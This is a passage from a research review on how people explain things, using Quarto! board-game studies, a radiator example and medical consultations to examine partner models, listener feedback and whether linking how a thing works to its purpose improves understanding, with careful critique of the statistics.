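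The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because function and Relevance differ. Function in the American studies usually meant what a whole machine or organ is for, while Relevance in the Quarto! study was mostly about strategy, difficulty and the point of particular rules. Hardly anyone needs to be told what a board game is for. An explainer can cover that in one short sentence, "it's a parlour game", and Fisher and colleagues found that explainers who say this do so at the very start.

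Seen this way, many Quarto! explanations follow roughly the order that the American participants preferred. They first say what kind of thing the game is, then how it works, and later explain the point of individual moves. This reading seems more convincing to me than a real conflict between explainers and listeners, but it depends on matching two sets of categories that nobody designed to fit together. A better test would use a device whose purpose the listener can't guess. If explainers still began with its parts, they would be going against the stated preference.

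Terfloth and colleagues propose a different experiment, in which the listener has a purpose. For example, a listener who wants to build or program the game would need the Architecture, while one who wants to know whether it would make a good present for a friend could perhaps do without most of it. The experiment would show whether explainers notice this difference.

We can't tell which order works better from what explainers do or what people say they prefer. When McCarthy and colleagues taught people about unfamiliar machines and organs in both orders, the order made no significant difference to their test scores.

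Board games are also unusually well suited to explanations that start with the parts. Players need to know the shapes of the pieces in Quarto!, and an explainer can describe them all in a minute. Terfloth and colleagues note that people can often use digital artifacts without knowing their Architecture, and that a more complex artifact might have too many parts for an explainer to lay out at the start or for a listener to remember. Both points apply to an AI system that assesses loan applications. An applicant can receive its decision without knowing anything about the model, and even a short description of its components could take longer than the applicant is willing to listen.

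## How do explainers judge what the listener knows and wants, and do they act on it?

Explainers mostly begin with the parts of a thing because that suits their own plan, and they know almost nothing about the listener yet. Over the next few minutes, they build a partner model from the listener's questions, nods and frowns. The model can be wrong, and even when it is right, the explainer may not act on it, as when Jonas sees that Mara only wants a warm room but tells her about the wax capsule anyway.

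### What nine explainers believed about their listeners

*Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues, 2024) examines what goes into such a model through interviews with nine students who each explained Quarto! to a stranger, again without the game in the room. Before the two met, a researcher asked the explainer what the listener knew and enjoyed about board games, which the explainer could only guess. After the explanation, the explainer gave another interview and then did a video recall with scenes from the start, middle and end of the conversation. The interviews took about an hour per explainer. The team sorted 991 remarks by whether they concerned the listener's knowledge or interests, and whether they concerned Architecture or Relevance.

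The explainers assumed that listeners they had never seen would know that board games have pieces, turns and a goal, that people play them for company, and how to develop a strategy. Many of these assumptions came from their own knowledge of games. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson thought that people usually start with their own knowledge as a model of what anyone knows, then correct it as they find out about a particular person. Wittwer (2005), in *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons*, applied this theory to computer helpdesks.

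The nine explainers corrected their views of the listener during the conversation. At the start, their beliefs were mostly about whether the listener knew the pieces, the rules and the goal. By the middle, listeners were asking questions and making comments, and the explainers described what their listeners understood and what was still missing with much more confidence. One said that the listener "needed my experience on how to recognize situations". Relevance accounted for 19 per cent of all remarks about what listeners knew of Quarto! in scenes from the start, 27 per cent in the middle, 31 per cent at the end and 37 per cent in the interview after the explanation.

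Some of this rise would have happened even if the explainers had never looked at their listeners, because explainers talk about strategy later and so start to believe later that the listener knows something about it. Schaffer and colleagues found that the early beliefs matched the content of the recorded explanations fairly well. This shows that explainers remember what they have covered, which is easier than knowing what the listener took in. The team interviewed only the explainers, so it could not check whether their firm beliefs were correct.

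### What the listener wants to know

Explainers had more trouble with the listener's interests. The table counts their remarks about what the listener wanted to know, and separates interests the explainer inferred from those the listener had expressed in a question or comment.

| Stage | Architecture, inferred | Architecture, expressed | Relevance, inferred | Relevance, expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
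| Before they met | 58 | 0 | 107 | 0 |
| Start of the explanation | 15 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 16 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| End | 2 | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| Interview afterwards | 49 | 34 | 45 | 20 |

Before meeting the listener, explainers talked mostly about Relevance. They expected someone who would enjoy winning, learning something and spending time with other people. Once the explanation began, these expectations almost vanished. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the explainers saw no need to explain what games are for because they assumed everyone knows.

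The interviewers' wording probably contributed too. In the first interview, they asked what the listener enjoyed about board games. During video recall, they asked about the listener's "knowledge needs" because people in the pilot studies had given only short answers about interests. Someone asked what a listener needed to know will think of rules and pieces before fun, so the drop from 107 remarks to 2 doesn't show that explainers forgot why people play games.

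Schaffer and colleagues conclude that explainers struggled to anticipate interest in Relevance in particular and learned of it when listeners spoke up. Listeners asked, for example, about the complexity of the game, the point of a rule, or what the explainer had learned from playing. But the counts suggest a more general problem. Across the recalled scenes, explainers had inferred 6 of the 27 Relevance interests they mentioned (22 per cent) and 33 of the 118 Architecture interests (28 per cent). That difference means little with nine explainers, some of whom mentioned the same interest repeatedly. The better evidence for a special difficulty with Relevance is that the few inferences about it in the middle of the explanations were also coded as Architecture, so nobody had inferred an interest in Relevance alone at that stage.

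On both sides, explainers mostly knew what listeners wanted because the listeners had told them. At the end of the explanations, 27 of the 29 remarks about interests concerned something the listener had said. An explainer whose listener said little would have had very little evidence of what the listener wanted.

### Stopping before the listener has understood everything

By the end, the explainers thought their listeners had understood most of the game but not all of it. Listeners still had no clear picture of what Quarto! looks like and did not really know what to do in a given position. The explainers nevertheless felt they had explained enough. *Perception and Consideration of the Explainees' Needs for Satisfying Explanations*, a shorter report by Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues on the same nine explanations, gives two reasons for this. Some details matter less than others, and some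 things are hard to explain in the abstract, so the listener has to try them out.

This is reasonable for the look of the game, because a listener will see the board as soon as someone opens the box. It is harder to justify for knowing what to do in a given position, because the researchers had asked for an explanation that would let the listener win. In the terms introduced earlier, the explainers had provided comprehension but left the listener to gain much of the enabledness by playing a first game. They may have been right that talk alone couldn't provide it.

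Many of these explainers also noticed the gaps only when they watched the recording, so they can't have decided to stop in spite of them. *Retrospective Video Recall for Analyzing Cognitive Processes in Naturalistic Explanations* compares video recall with thinking aloud, in which people report their thoughts as they have them. Thinking aloud would be awkward here, since the listener would hear every doubt the explainer had about them. Schaffer and colleagues still draw rules from these interviews for when an AI system should continue or stop, so it matters how many of the gaps explainers noticed at the time.

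Besides the listener's knowledge and interests, Schaffer and colleagues include emotions, motivation and ability to understand in the partner model, though they did not study these last three. Gladow and Buhl (2026) later also used interviews to study partner models, in *Partner models of explainers*. Interviews are a good way to learn what a partner model contains, because only the explainer can say what he had in mind, but researchers need to test the listener to find out whether he was right.

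### How accurate are these judgements?

In a 2004 study cited by Schaffer and colleagues, Chi, Siler and Jeong used data from an earlier tutoring study to compare tutors' views of their students' understanding with the students' own. Tutors could judge how much of the correct account a student had learned, but they were very poor at identifying a student's mistaken beliefs. They tended to overestimate what students had right and underestimate what they had wrong.

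In the radiator example, a tutor like this would notice that Mara couldn't say what the number on the valve meant. He would probably miss that she thought of the valve as a tap. People who start from their own knowledge can check which parts of it the listener shares, but this does not tell them what the listener believes in place of the rest.

Teaching experience helps with part of the task. When 21 teachers and 25 university students tutored learners on the human circulatory system, the teachers were better at judging whether a learner knew a lot or a little about a concept.

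Expertise in a subject can make explainers worse at judging their listeners. Wittwer describes two experiments by Pamela Hinds in which experts consistently underestimated how hard a complex task would be for laypeople, a problem she called the curse of expertise. He also cites Alty and Coombs, who analysed face-to-face conversations between computer experts and their clients in 1981. Although the experts could see and hear their clients, they rarely tried to find out what a client already knew or checked whether the client was following, and clients often did not understand the advice.

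Explainers who notice a misunderstanding may still respond to it poorly. *Diagnosis and repair?*, a study of online medical advice by Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues, describes two problems from earlier research on tutors and other experts. Experts generally don't notice how a layperson's understanding differs from the correct account. When they do, they often just state the correct information without explaining what was wrong with the layperson's version. Jonas could have told Mara, correctly, that 3 means about 20 degrees, and she would still have pictured a tap.

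Explainers also have to remember what they learn about a listener. In *Remembering others' knowledge*, Ülker and Bodemer (2026) introduced 168 people to a simulated learning partner described as an expert, an intermediate or a novice. The participants then saw how much the partner knew about individual topics and later had to recall it. When they couldn't remember, they guessed based on the label, overestimating what experts knew and underestimating what novices knew. They did not remember surprising facts best, such as a topic the expert knew little about, although Ülker and Bodemer had expected them to.

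That experiment didn't involve explaining, and the partner wasn't real. Still, an explainer who has decided that his listener is "no good with technology" may forget that she does understand one relevant thing, and explain it to her again.

### What happens when experts get better information

If experts explain badly because they misjudge the listener, accurate information about the listener should help. *Information about a layperson's knowledge supports experts* (Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl, 2005) tested this with 60 pairs, each with an advanced computer science student as the expert and a psychology or humanities student as the layperson. They sat in separate rooms and exchanged written messages, as people do with a helpdesk. The layperson sent six prepared questions about the internet. Three asked the expert to explain a term, such as "FTP server". The other three described a problem,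 such as a printer that printed only one section of a web page, and asked how to solve it and why it occurred.

In one condition, the expert could see a short form rating the layperson's general computer knowledge, internet knowledge and familiarity with two technical terms relevant to the question. The ratings came from tests the layperson had just taken. In the second condition there was no form, and in the third the form showed ratings the researchers had drawn at random from other laypeople's results.

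The random ratings test whether the form helps simply by reminding experts that somebody with limited knowledge will read their answer. If so, wrong ratings should help as much as right ones.

The laypeople tried to answer all six questions before and after the exchange, and raters scored each answer from 0 to 3. The average score rose by 1.52 points when the expert had accurate ratings, by 0.99 with no form, and by 0.80 with random ratings. Laypeople also asked fewer follow-up questions when the expert had accurate ratings, about two per session compared with more than four in each of the other conditions. Most of the follow-up questions came from people who had not understood the answer.

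This is good evidence that accurate information helps, but much weaker evidence that false information does harm, because 0.80 and 0.99 are close for groups of about twenty pairs. The main statistical test doesn't show whether it does, since it in effect compared accurate ratings with random ones and gave no weight to the condition without a form.

In another experiment, Wittwer gave experts estimates of laypeople's knowledge that were too high or too low. The experts believed the estimates and adapted their explanations to them, and underestimates harmed laypeople's learning as much as overestimates did. Laypeople whose knowledge was overestimated asked more questions because they couldn't follow the explanation, while those whose knowledge was underestimated mainly asked for information it had left out. A program that adapts its explanations to a computed model of the listener would run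 the same risk whenever that model was wrong.

So experts adapt readily to a listener once someone tells them what the listener knows, but how they do it is less clear. In the first experiment, they wrote somewhat longer answers for people with lower ratings (a correlation of −0.32), but Wittwer found no substantial link between the ratings and the number of examples or technical terms. The experts may have adapted in ways that these counts don't capture, such as by choosing which terms to explain.

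Unlike Jonas, these experts could also think before typing, revise before sending, and see the ratings on the screen throughout. Someone explaining face to face gets more signs from the listener but has much less time to interpret them.

### Listeners who wanted one side or the other

The helpdesk experiments concerned what listeners know, but research on Quarto! has also varied what they want. Researchers in TRR 318's *Project A04*, where Schaffer and Terfloth both work, expected explainers to choose between Architecture and Relevance partly according to the listener's expertise and interests. This is hard to test with ordinary listeners, because their interests vary and shift as they learn. The researchers therefore used confederates, who work for the experimenters while posing as participants. The confederates pretended not to know what the explainer was about to describe, and showed interest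 in either its Architecture or its Relevance.

The preprint *Do Explainers Perceive the Explainees' Specific Interests and Knowledge?* reports an experiment of this kind with 65 participants. The explainers watched six moments from their own explanation and answered questionnaires about what the listener had wanted and known at each one. Their ratings of the listener's interests differed significantly depending on which side the confederate had shown interest in. Their ratings of the listener's knowledge also differed in this way, and they changed from one moment to the next.

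That is encouraging, though the confederates made the task fairly easy by showing their interest explicitly. The nine explainers in the interview study also recognised interests that listeners had expressed, and had trouble only with guessing them beforehand. The experiment confirms with a larger sample that explainers can recognise expressed interests, but it didn't test whether they can guess them beforehand.

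*Navigating the dual nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also reports what explainers then said, in an experiment where 72 participants explained Quarto!. Relevance made up 28 per cent of explainers' utterances when the listener showed interest in Architecture, and 40 per cent when the listener showed interest in Relevance. Explainers did adapt, but about 60 per cent of what they said to listeners who had clearly shown interest in Relevance was still about Architecture.

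The two reports may share participants. They use the same manipulation, both cover what explainers thought the listener wanted and knew, and the 65 participants in one could be a subset of the 72 in the other. Unless the samples turn out to be separate, the reports should not count as two independent confirmations that explainers notice a listener's interest.

Terfloth and colleagues found that explainers recognised when a listener was interested in Relevance, but thought that both kinds of listener were equally interested in Architecture. The researchers suggest that explainers assume from the start that every listener is interested in Architecture. An explainer who assumes this will hear "what's the point of that rule?" as a request for something extra. He adds some Relevance but sees no reason to cut the description of the pieces, because he thinks the listener wants that too.

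The recordings from 2023 fit this reading. Those listeners had no script, and Relevance made up about 31 per cent of the coded segments, close to the 28 per cent for confederates who showed an interest in Architecture. A listener who shows interest in Architecture seems to get roughly the explanation anyone would get. The comparison is rough because the studies had different participants and may have divided the talk into segments differently.

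Percentages can also hide how much explainers changed. Suppose an explainer makes 100 remarks to a listener who is interested in Architecture, 72 about Architecture and 28 about Relevance. With a listener who prefers Relevance, he makes the same 72 remarks about Architecture, because he thinks the game makes no sense without them. To bring Relevance up to 40 per cent, he has to make 48 remarks about it, 71 per cent more than before. If explainers did this, they adapted a good deal, and their explanations got longer. But the percentages would be the same if they kept to 100 remarks and replaced only 12 about Architecture with remarks about Relevance.

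### An unexpected result about gestures

The researchers also counted gestures. An iconic gesture depicts what the speaker is talking about, such as holding up a thumb and finger to show how tall a piece is. A pragmatic gesture helps manage the conversation, like an open palm that presents a point to the listener. Lohmer, Terfloth and Kern (2023) had already studied both kinds in explanations of Quarto!, along with the division between Architecture and Relevance.

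Terfloth and colleagues found that explainers used iconic gestures less often with listeners interested in Architecture (8.7 per cent) than with those interested in Relevance (13.7 per cent), a significant difference. One might expect the reverse, since pieces and boards have shapes that hands can show. The rate of pragmatic gestures was about the same in both cases.

One possible reason is that strategy is hard to describe without a board. An explainer can say "tall" or "round" and be fairly sure that the listener understands, but to explain why a move is dangerous, he may have to place three imaginary pieces in a row and point to the gap. If explainers were using gestures to make up for the missing board, the difference should shrink when a real one is on the table. This explanation is a guess, and because the result contradicts the researchers' prediction, it needs a second experiment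 before anyone builds on it. Still, the result suggests that explainers changed more than the topic when they adapted, which a count of utterances would miss.

### Why explainers did not adapt further

Terfloth and colleagues leave open whether explanations contain so much Architecture because of people's intuitions about teaching or because understanding a technical artifact requires it. Schaffer and colleagues' interviews suggest a third possible reason, that explainers have too much to do at once.

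Several of the nine explainers said they couldn't always attend to the listener because they were concentrating on the explanation. This is believable, and it helps explain why they rarely guessed an interest before the listener voiced it. It explains the later experiment less well, because the explainers there did notice what the listener wanted. They may still have found it too hard to reorganise a half-finished explanation.

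Other evidence suggests that people plan explanations mainly around the subject even without a live conversation. In *Internet Experts' Planning of Explanations for Laypersons*, experts rated how extensively they would cover particular concepts when explaining a topic such as the World Wide Web. The researchers varied how important each concept was, what the layperson wanted to do and how much the layperson knew. The experts considered all three, but the concepts mattered most. The strain of conversation can't explain this result, because the experts had no listener to watch and nothing to say aloud.

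Habit is harder to rule out. Many people who tutor their peers mostly summarise the material and lecture, a tendency that *Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching* calls a knowledge-telling bias. Describing all the pieces of a game before saying how to win could be a mild case of it. In TRR 318's summary of the experiment, Terfloth says explainers adapted to their listeners "provided that this was consistent with their own explanatory plan". That fits the reasons explainers gave in 2023, but it doesn't show where the plan came from. They could have picked it up from teachers and rulebooks, or worked out that this particular game requires it.

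Explaining Quarto! probably does require covering much of the pieces and rules, since a listener who is supposed to win needs to know them even if she cares only about strategy. *The role of interactive gestures in explanatory interactions* analyses gestures in 26 explanations of the game and likewise concludes that describing the physical parts "seems to be essential for explaining". However, that conclusion comes from observing what explainers do, and even if they all describe the parts, they may do so out of habit rather than because the listener needs it.

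The subject and the task together are the most likely reason Architecture stayed so high. They require a minimum amount of Architecture, but they don't explain why it took up 60 per cent of the talk, and habit may account for some of the rest. A test with a device that people can use without knowing how it works, such as a wireless speaker, would help to separate habit from the demands of the subject. If explainers still spent most of their time on the parts, the subject would not be the reason.

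None of this shows whether explainers should have adapted more. The confederates already knew Quarto!, so the researchers could not measure whether a listener learned more from an explanation with 40 per cent Relevance than from one with 28 per cent.

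## How does the listener shape the explanation?

Listeners who speak up tell the explainer what they want to know. They also affect how long the explanation lasts and what it covers, even though the explainer usually does most of the talking.

### One-sided and two-sided phases

Designers of interactive XAI tools often assume that the system explains first and the user asks questions afterwards. In *Exploring Monological and Dialogical Phases in Naturally Occurring Explanations*, Fisher, Lohmer and colleagues (2022) looked at whether people keep to that order. They recorded eleven consultations at a children's surgery clinic in Bielefeld, where doctors explained an operation to parents or other guardians. These explanations were about an operation rather than a device, but unlike the Quarto! explanations, they would have happened without the researchers.

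The team divided the talk into one-sided phases, in which one person does the talking, and two-sided phases, in which both take turns. During a one-sided phase, the listener can still nod or say "mhm" to show attention or understanding without taking a turn. Linguists call these signals backchannels.

One-sided phases took up 73.5 per cent of the time on average, and between 58 and 91 per cent in individual consultations. Every consultation opened with the doctor talking alone, then alternated between two-sided and one-sided phases. The opening was the longest phase in only three of the eleven consultations.

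In one consultation, a doctor told a parent how the team would set their child's broken bone. They would pull it straight while the child was asleep and fix the ends with two or three wires. The parent said "mhm" a couple of times, then asked permission to ask a question and said they thought a colleague had already tried that. The doctor confirmed this and explained that the bone had improved only a little and might shift further. Without the parent's question, the doctor might not have explained why the child needed a second procedure.

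Listeners opened most of the two-sided phases (52 of 78), and doctors opened most of the one-sided ones (75 of 85). In one unusual consultation, the doctor opened ten two-sided phases and the listeners opened eight one-sided ones. Without that consultation, listeners opened about three quarters of the two-sided phases and hardly any of the one-sided ones.

All eleven consultations took place at one hospital, and at the end guardians had to consent to the operation. That gave doctors a reason to explain everything and guardians a strong reason to ask questions. Mara has much less at stake with a radiator, so she might nod instead of asking and find out later.

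### What listeners ask about

In *Explain with, rather than explain to*, Fisher, Rohlfing and colleagues (2025) studied the questions listeners asked in 20 pairs of English-speaking adults from the ECOLANG corpus of recorded conversations. The explainers had watched videos about twelve tools, musical instruments, foods and animals that their listeners were not expected to know. Each pair talked for four to five minutes with the objects in front of them and for the same time without them. Half the pairs started with the objects. The researchers sorted the questions into six types.

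| Type of question | What the listener wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The object's name or its spelling | "How do you spell that?" |
| Function | What the object or a part of it does, or how to use it | "What does that do?" |
| Fact | Other information about it | "Where do they live?" |
| Reassurance | To check that they heard correctly or that the explainer is serious | "Really?" |
| Procedure | To settle how the session should go on | "Can I try?" |
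| Personal | The partner's own experience | "Have you played it before?" |

Each listener asked between 9 and 73 questions, with an average of 29. Most were about facts and names. The researchers had expected the presence of the objects to change what people asked, but it affected only questions about function. Listeners asked 2.95 of these on average when they could see the objects and 1.05 when they couldn't.

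This study is small, but it bears on the Quarto! research, where the table was always empty. Explainers there relied on questions to learn that a listener was interested in Relevance. If people ask less about what a thing does when they can't see it, listeners may have asked fewer of those questions because the table was empty, although function and Relevance only partly match.

After the conversation, the listeners took a test in which they saw a picture, heard a name and decided whether the two matched. They got 80 per cent right, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. Listeners who had asked for more names while the objects were present recognised more of them (a correlation of 0.60). No other type of question was reliably related to the score.

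This correlation doesn't show that asking for a name helps people remember it. The experimenters had told the listeners beforehand that they would be tested on names, so anyone determined to do well had a reason both to ask for names and to memorise them. To separate the effect of asking from the effect of motivation, researchers would have to assign some listeners to ask for names and others only to hear the same names.

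When the objects were absent, the correlation for name questions was 0.35, too low to be significant with so few people. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people learn a name more easily when they hear it while looking at the object. This is plausible, especially since the test used pictures, but with 20 listeners the difference between 0.60 and 0.35 could easily be due to chance.

### When the listener adds nothing

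Listeners can contribute in other ways than by asking questions. Fisher's dissertation includes a 2025 manuscript, written with Katharina Rohlfing, about listeners' substantive moves. A move is an utterance that expresses a single idea, and it is substantive if it adds something about the subject, asks about it or puts earlier content into new words. For example, one listener made a substantive move by comparing Quarto! to nine men's morris, which nobody had mentioned yet. Agreeing, or repeating "a row of four" word for word, doesn't count.

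The idea comes from tutoring research by Michelene Chi and her colleagues, who argued that students learn partly from what they contribute themselves. Fisher and Rohlfing studied how listeners' contributions affect the explainer. They compared 64 ordinary pairs with 41 explainers who each spoke to one of three trained listeners. The trained listeners gave neutral backchannels and otherwise said almost nothing. In both studies, the game was again not in the room.

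| Average per explanation | Ordinary listeners | Quiet listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Length in minutes | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of the 69 pieces of information the explainer mentioned | 49% | 37% |
| Explainer's moves | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Times the explainer rephrased their own earlier remarks | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Examples the explainer gave | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Explainer's questions to check understanding | 1.0 | 1.0 |

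When the listener was quiet, explanations were less than half as long but lost only about a quarter of their content, roughly eight of 34 pieces of information. Explainers still covered most of the basics but cut back much more on restating points in different words.

The last row is the most worrying because explainers asked about one checking question per explanation in both groups, even though a listener who only nods gives them good reason to check more often. The explanations to nodding listeners were shorter, so the rate per minute was higher, but one question is still very little when the explainer has no other way to judge what the listener understands.

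Ordinary listeners made about 14 substantive moves each, six of them factual questions about the game. They were the first to mention about four pieces of information per conversation, usually by asking, and explainers took up 83 per cent of these. That could account for three or four of the missing eight. The rest may be things explainers added while answering, or because an interested listener encouraged them to go on. In the ordinary pairs, the number of moves the explainer made was the main predictor of how much the two people covered together, and adding the number of substantive listener moves did not improve the prediction. This would make sense if listeners influence the explanation mostly by getting explainers to talk.

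The comparison is limited because it draws on two separate studies, whose explainers may have differed in other ways. Some explainers may also have wanted to finish because it was odd to talk to a stranger who did little but murmur "mhm". Fisher and Rohlfing accept that the conversations might have felt unnatural. In a third study in the dissertation, 43 explainers met trained listeners who asked questions and summarised, and their explanations lasted 7 minutes 44 seconds on average. This makes it less likely that having a trained listener was enough by itself to shorten the explanations.

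A larger problem is that the manuscript uses the amount of information covered as a measure of quality. The quiet listeners, like the confederates in the experiment on listeners' interests, already knew the game, so testing them could not have shown whether the shorter explanations taught less. As Miller stressed, explanations are selective, and two and a half minutes on the right points might help a newcomer more than five and a half minutes on everything. The experiment provides good evidence that active listeners get more information from explainers, but no evidence that they understand more as a result.

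### Four levels of feedback

Explainers with quiet listeners still had the nods and the "mhm". How much these are worth depends on what they are feedback about. Allwood, Nivre and Ahlsén (1992), in *On the Semantics and Pragmatics of Linguistic Feedback*, distinguish four levels:

- Contact: whether the listener is still taking part in the conversation.
- Perception: whether the listener has heard or seen what the explainer produced.
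- Understanding: whether the listener has grasped what it means.
- Attitude: how the listener reacts to it, for instance with interest, doubt or refusal.

In a later paper, Allwood and Ahlsén (1999) describe feedback as showing whether someone is both willing and able to continue at each level. A guest may be able to follow a lecture on heating valves but unwilling to hear any more of it. An explainer who mistakes her short answers for confusion will explain more.

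The levels partly build on each other. If Mara has understood Jonas's sentence, she must have heard it, but she can hear it without understanding it. Trouble arises when an explainer mistakes evidence of a lower level for evidence of a higher one. "Mhm" can be evidence of either. *Predicting States of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions Using Cognitive Load-Related Linguistic Cues* (2026) cites earlier studies in which "mhm" and the German "ja" were efficient signals of understanding. In the consultation about the broken bone, though, Fisher and colleagues interpret the parent's "mhm" as a sign of participation that lets the doctor go on, which requires only contact and perception.

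Suppose Jonas has just told Mara that the number on the valve sets the temperature at which the radiator shuts off. If she says nothing, she may be thinking it over, or she may not have heard him. He would have to look at her face to be sure he even has her attention.

If she nods, he can be fairly confident that she is listening and heard him. She may also have understood, but he shouldn't count on it, because her first nod came just before she turned the valve to 5.

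If she asks, "So would it warm up faster on 5?", he learns much more. She heard him, wants to know more, and hasn't yet worked out what the shut-off temperature means for the speed of heating. He can't tell whether she believes that 5 is faster or is only checking. He can answer the question either way, but if she believes it, he also needs to address why.

Now suppose she says, "Right, so on 5 it lets in more hot water and the room heats up faster." She is paying attention and seems satisfied, but her restatement shows that she still thinks of the valve as a tap. Tutors are poor at detecting such mistaken beliefs unaided, so Jonas would probably have missed hers if she hadn't put the explanation in her own words. If she had repeated his sentence exactly, he would have learned only that she had heard it.

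What a listener says about her own understanding deserves less trust than her restatement of the explanation. Fisher and Rohlfing count remarks such as "it sounds like I would be able to do it now" as substantive, in a category that also includes wishes and feelings. That category was the second most common kind of substantive move among ordinary listeners. The explainer can learn from a remark about understanding how confident the listener feels, but the illusion of explanatory depth can make that confidence misleading.

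### Listeners who do not know what to ask

Someone writing a leaflet or making a printed chart can't hear readers ask questions or restate the explanation wrongly. The quiet-listener experiment suggests that explainers with almost nothing to react to may also drop several topics, many examples and most rephrasings. The experiment probably understates the loss in print, since its explainers could at least see somebody nodding.

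Letting listeners ask questions solves only part of this, because some use the opportunity much more than others. Ordinary Quarto! listeners each made between 2 and 43 substantive conversational moves. Some of the quieter ones may have needed less help, but others may not have known enough about the game to see what they were missing. These studies can't distinguish the two groups because they didn't compare each listener's questions with what that listener still had to learn.

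A false belief is an even greater obstacle than a gap in knowledge. People can ask what the number on a valve means if they don't know, but they have no reason to ask whether the valve works like a tap if they are already sure that it does.

Explainers often leave it to the listener to raise problems. Near the end of the consultation about the broken bone, the doctor asked whether there were further questions, and the parent said no. A parent would say that whether they had understood everything or had no idea what to ask. Jonas did better when he asked Mara what she would do if she came home to a cold room. She could answer without knowing what she had missed, and if she had said "turn it up to 5", he would have known what to explain next.

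## Does connecting how a thing works with what it is for help the listener?

When Jonas told Mara what the number on the valve meant, he connected a fact about the valve with what she wanted from it. De Ridder has suggested that explaining an artifact is a kind of design in reverse, in which the explainer traces a structure back to the purpose it was designed to serve. Neither Pennington's study of programmers nor the Quarto! studies described so far could show whether such connections help people understand.

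In *Bridging the Dual Nature*, Terfloth and colleagues reversed the roles from their earlier experiment, so that the explainers were confederates and the listeners were real newcomers to the game.

### Three ways to explain one game

Five student assistants gave all the explanations. They had played the listeners in the earlier experiment, and they took a half-hour workshop on distinguishing Architecture from Relevance. Each explained the game in all three ways being tested, which limits how much a gifted explainer could give one group an advantage. They improvised instead of learning a script, and the game was again not in the room. The listeners were students with an average age of 24, and many were training to be teachers.

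The rule that you choose your opponent's piece shows how the three kinds of explanation differ (the quotations are invented). An explainer who focuses on Architecture might say, "Once you've placed your piece, you pick one of the others and hand it over." One who focuses on Relevance might say, "It gets tense towards the end, because almost anything you hand over could lose you the game." One who links the two tells the listener both the rule and what it means for how to play, and might say, "You pick my piece, so if there are three tall ones in a row with a gap, you can only give me short ones. Count the short ones before you set up a row like that."

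| | Architecture group | Relevance group | Linked group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners tested | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| Explainer's utterances about Architecture | 72% | 26% | 44% |
| Explainer's utterances about Relevance | 6% | 57% | 39% |
| Average length of explanation | 266 seconds | 514 seconds | 455 seconds |

Most of the remaining utterances were fillers and small talk. Explanations that focused on how the thing works or on what it is for still contained a little of the other, because the conversation would have made no sense without it.

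Afterwards the listeners took a test of the two forms of understanding that Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish. For comprehension, they agreed or disagreed with about 25 statements on the game's parts, rules and strategy. For enabledness, they looked at pictures of six game situations and chose an answer for each from three to eight options.

Terfloth and colleagues expected the Architecture group to do better on comprehension than the Relevance group, and the Relevance group to do better on enabledness. They expected the linked group to outperform the other two groups on both measures.

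### What the listeners learned

In the comparison of all three groups, neither comprehension (p = .500) nor enabledness (p = .087) differed significantly. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the groups differed only by chance, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05.

Terfloth and colleagues then pooled the two focused groups and compared these 71 listeners with the 33 in the linked group. Comprehension again did not differ significantly (p = .349), but the linked group scored higher on enabledness (p = .030). The averages differed by a little under half a standard deviation (Hedges' g of about 0.46). The test statistics imply that a random listener from the linked group would outscore one from the focused groups about 63 times in 100, counting ties as half. The paper does not include average scores, but on a test like this one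 the gap would be roughly half a question out of six.

The original prediction was that linked explanations would beat each kind of focused explanation, and the pooled comparison does not quite test this. In separate comparisons, the linked group did not differ significantly from the Architecture group on enabledness (p = .156). Its difference from the Relevance group was significant (p = .020), but not after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .064). The paper's discussion nevertheless states that the linked group did significantly better than either focused group. The comparison with the Architecture group matters more in practice, because people who explain Quarto! without instructions already lean towards Architecture.

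Terfloth and colleagues describe the pooled comparison as planned, but they also justify it by noting that the two focused groups scored alike. They mention no preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis, made before the data come in), so readers can't know whether the researchers would have pooled the groups if their scores had differed.

### Why the focused groups scored alike

The Architecture and Relevance groups did about equally well, which is surprising given how different their explanations were. One possible reason is that listeners can infer how a thing works from what it is for, and vice versa. McCarthy and colleagues found this when they taught 80 adults either the function or the mechanism of something unfamiliar. They used two machines, such as a laser welder, and two body parts, such as a fish's swim bladder. Everyone then answered three multiple-choice questions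 about function and three about mechanism. Guessing would give an average of 0.75 correct out of three. People who had learned only the function got 1.97 of the mechanism questions right, and people who had learned only the mechanism got 2.13 of the function questions right. Pictures may have helped, but people clearly inferred a good deal that they hadn't been told.

The Quarto! test may also have missed a real difference. The researchers planned to score knowledge of Architecture and knowledge of Relevance separately, but the answers did not divide into those two groups, so they used a single combined score. A listener who knew the rules but little strategy could therefore get the same comprehension score as one who knew more strategy but fewer of the rules.

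Some of the questions were also too easy. If nearly everyone answers a question correctly, whichever explanation they heard, it can't show who understood more (a ceiling effect). This makes the lack of a difference in comprehension hard to interpret and weakens the paper's claim that linking helps people act but does not help them know. Linking might help with both, and an easy test would miss the improvement in comprehension.

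The experiment had about 35 people in each group and could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it may still matter which side an explainer emphasises.

### How firm is the gain in enabledness?

Six questions are not many for measuring a skill, and listeners who did well on one did not consistently do well on the others. The test's reliability was .49, where 1 would mean no random error. On the usual interpretation, about half of the variation in listeners' scores was noise, such as lucky guesses and misread pictures. A listener who got four questions right might easily get three or five on another set of the same kind.

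Terfloth and colleagues argue that their estimate is conservative because noise tends to hide real differences. That holds on average across many experiments, but not necessarily for one with a significant result. With groups of 71 and 33, a difference must reach about 0.42 standard deviations to be significant. If the measured difference would average 0.2 over many repetitions, this experiment could have reached significance only by overestimating that average more than twofold.

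The statistician Gelman (2017) traces part of science's replication crisis to this combination of small effects, noisy data and significance tests. Loken and Gelman (2017) argued that noise itself can inflate an effect, but Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023) challenges their argument. The concern about the Quarto! result applies either way, because paying attention only to significant results is enough to make effects look larger than they are.

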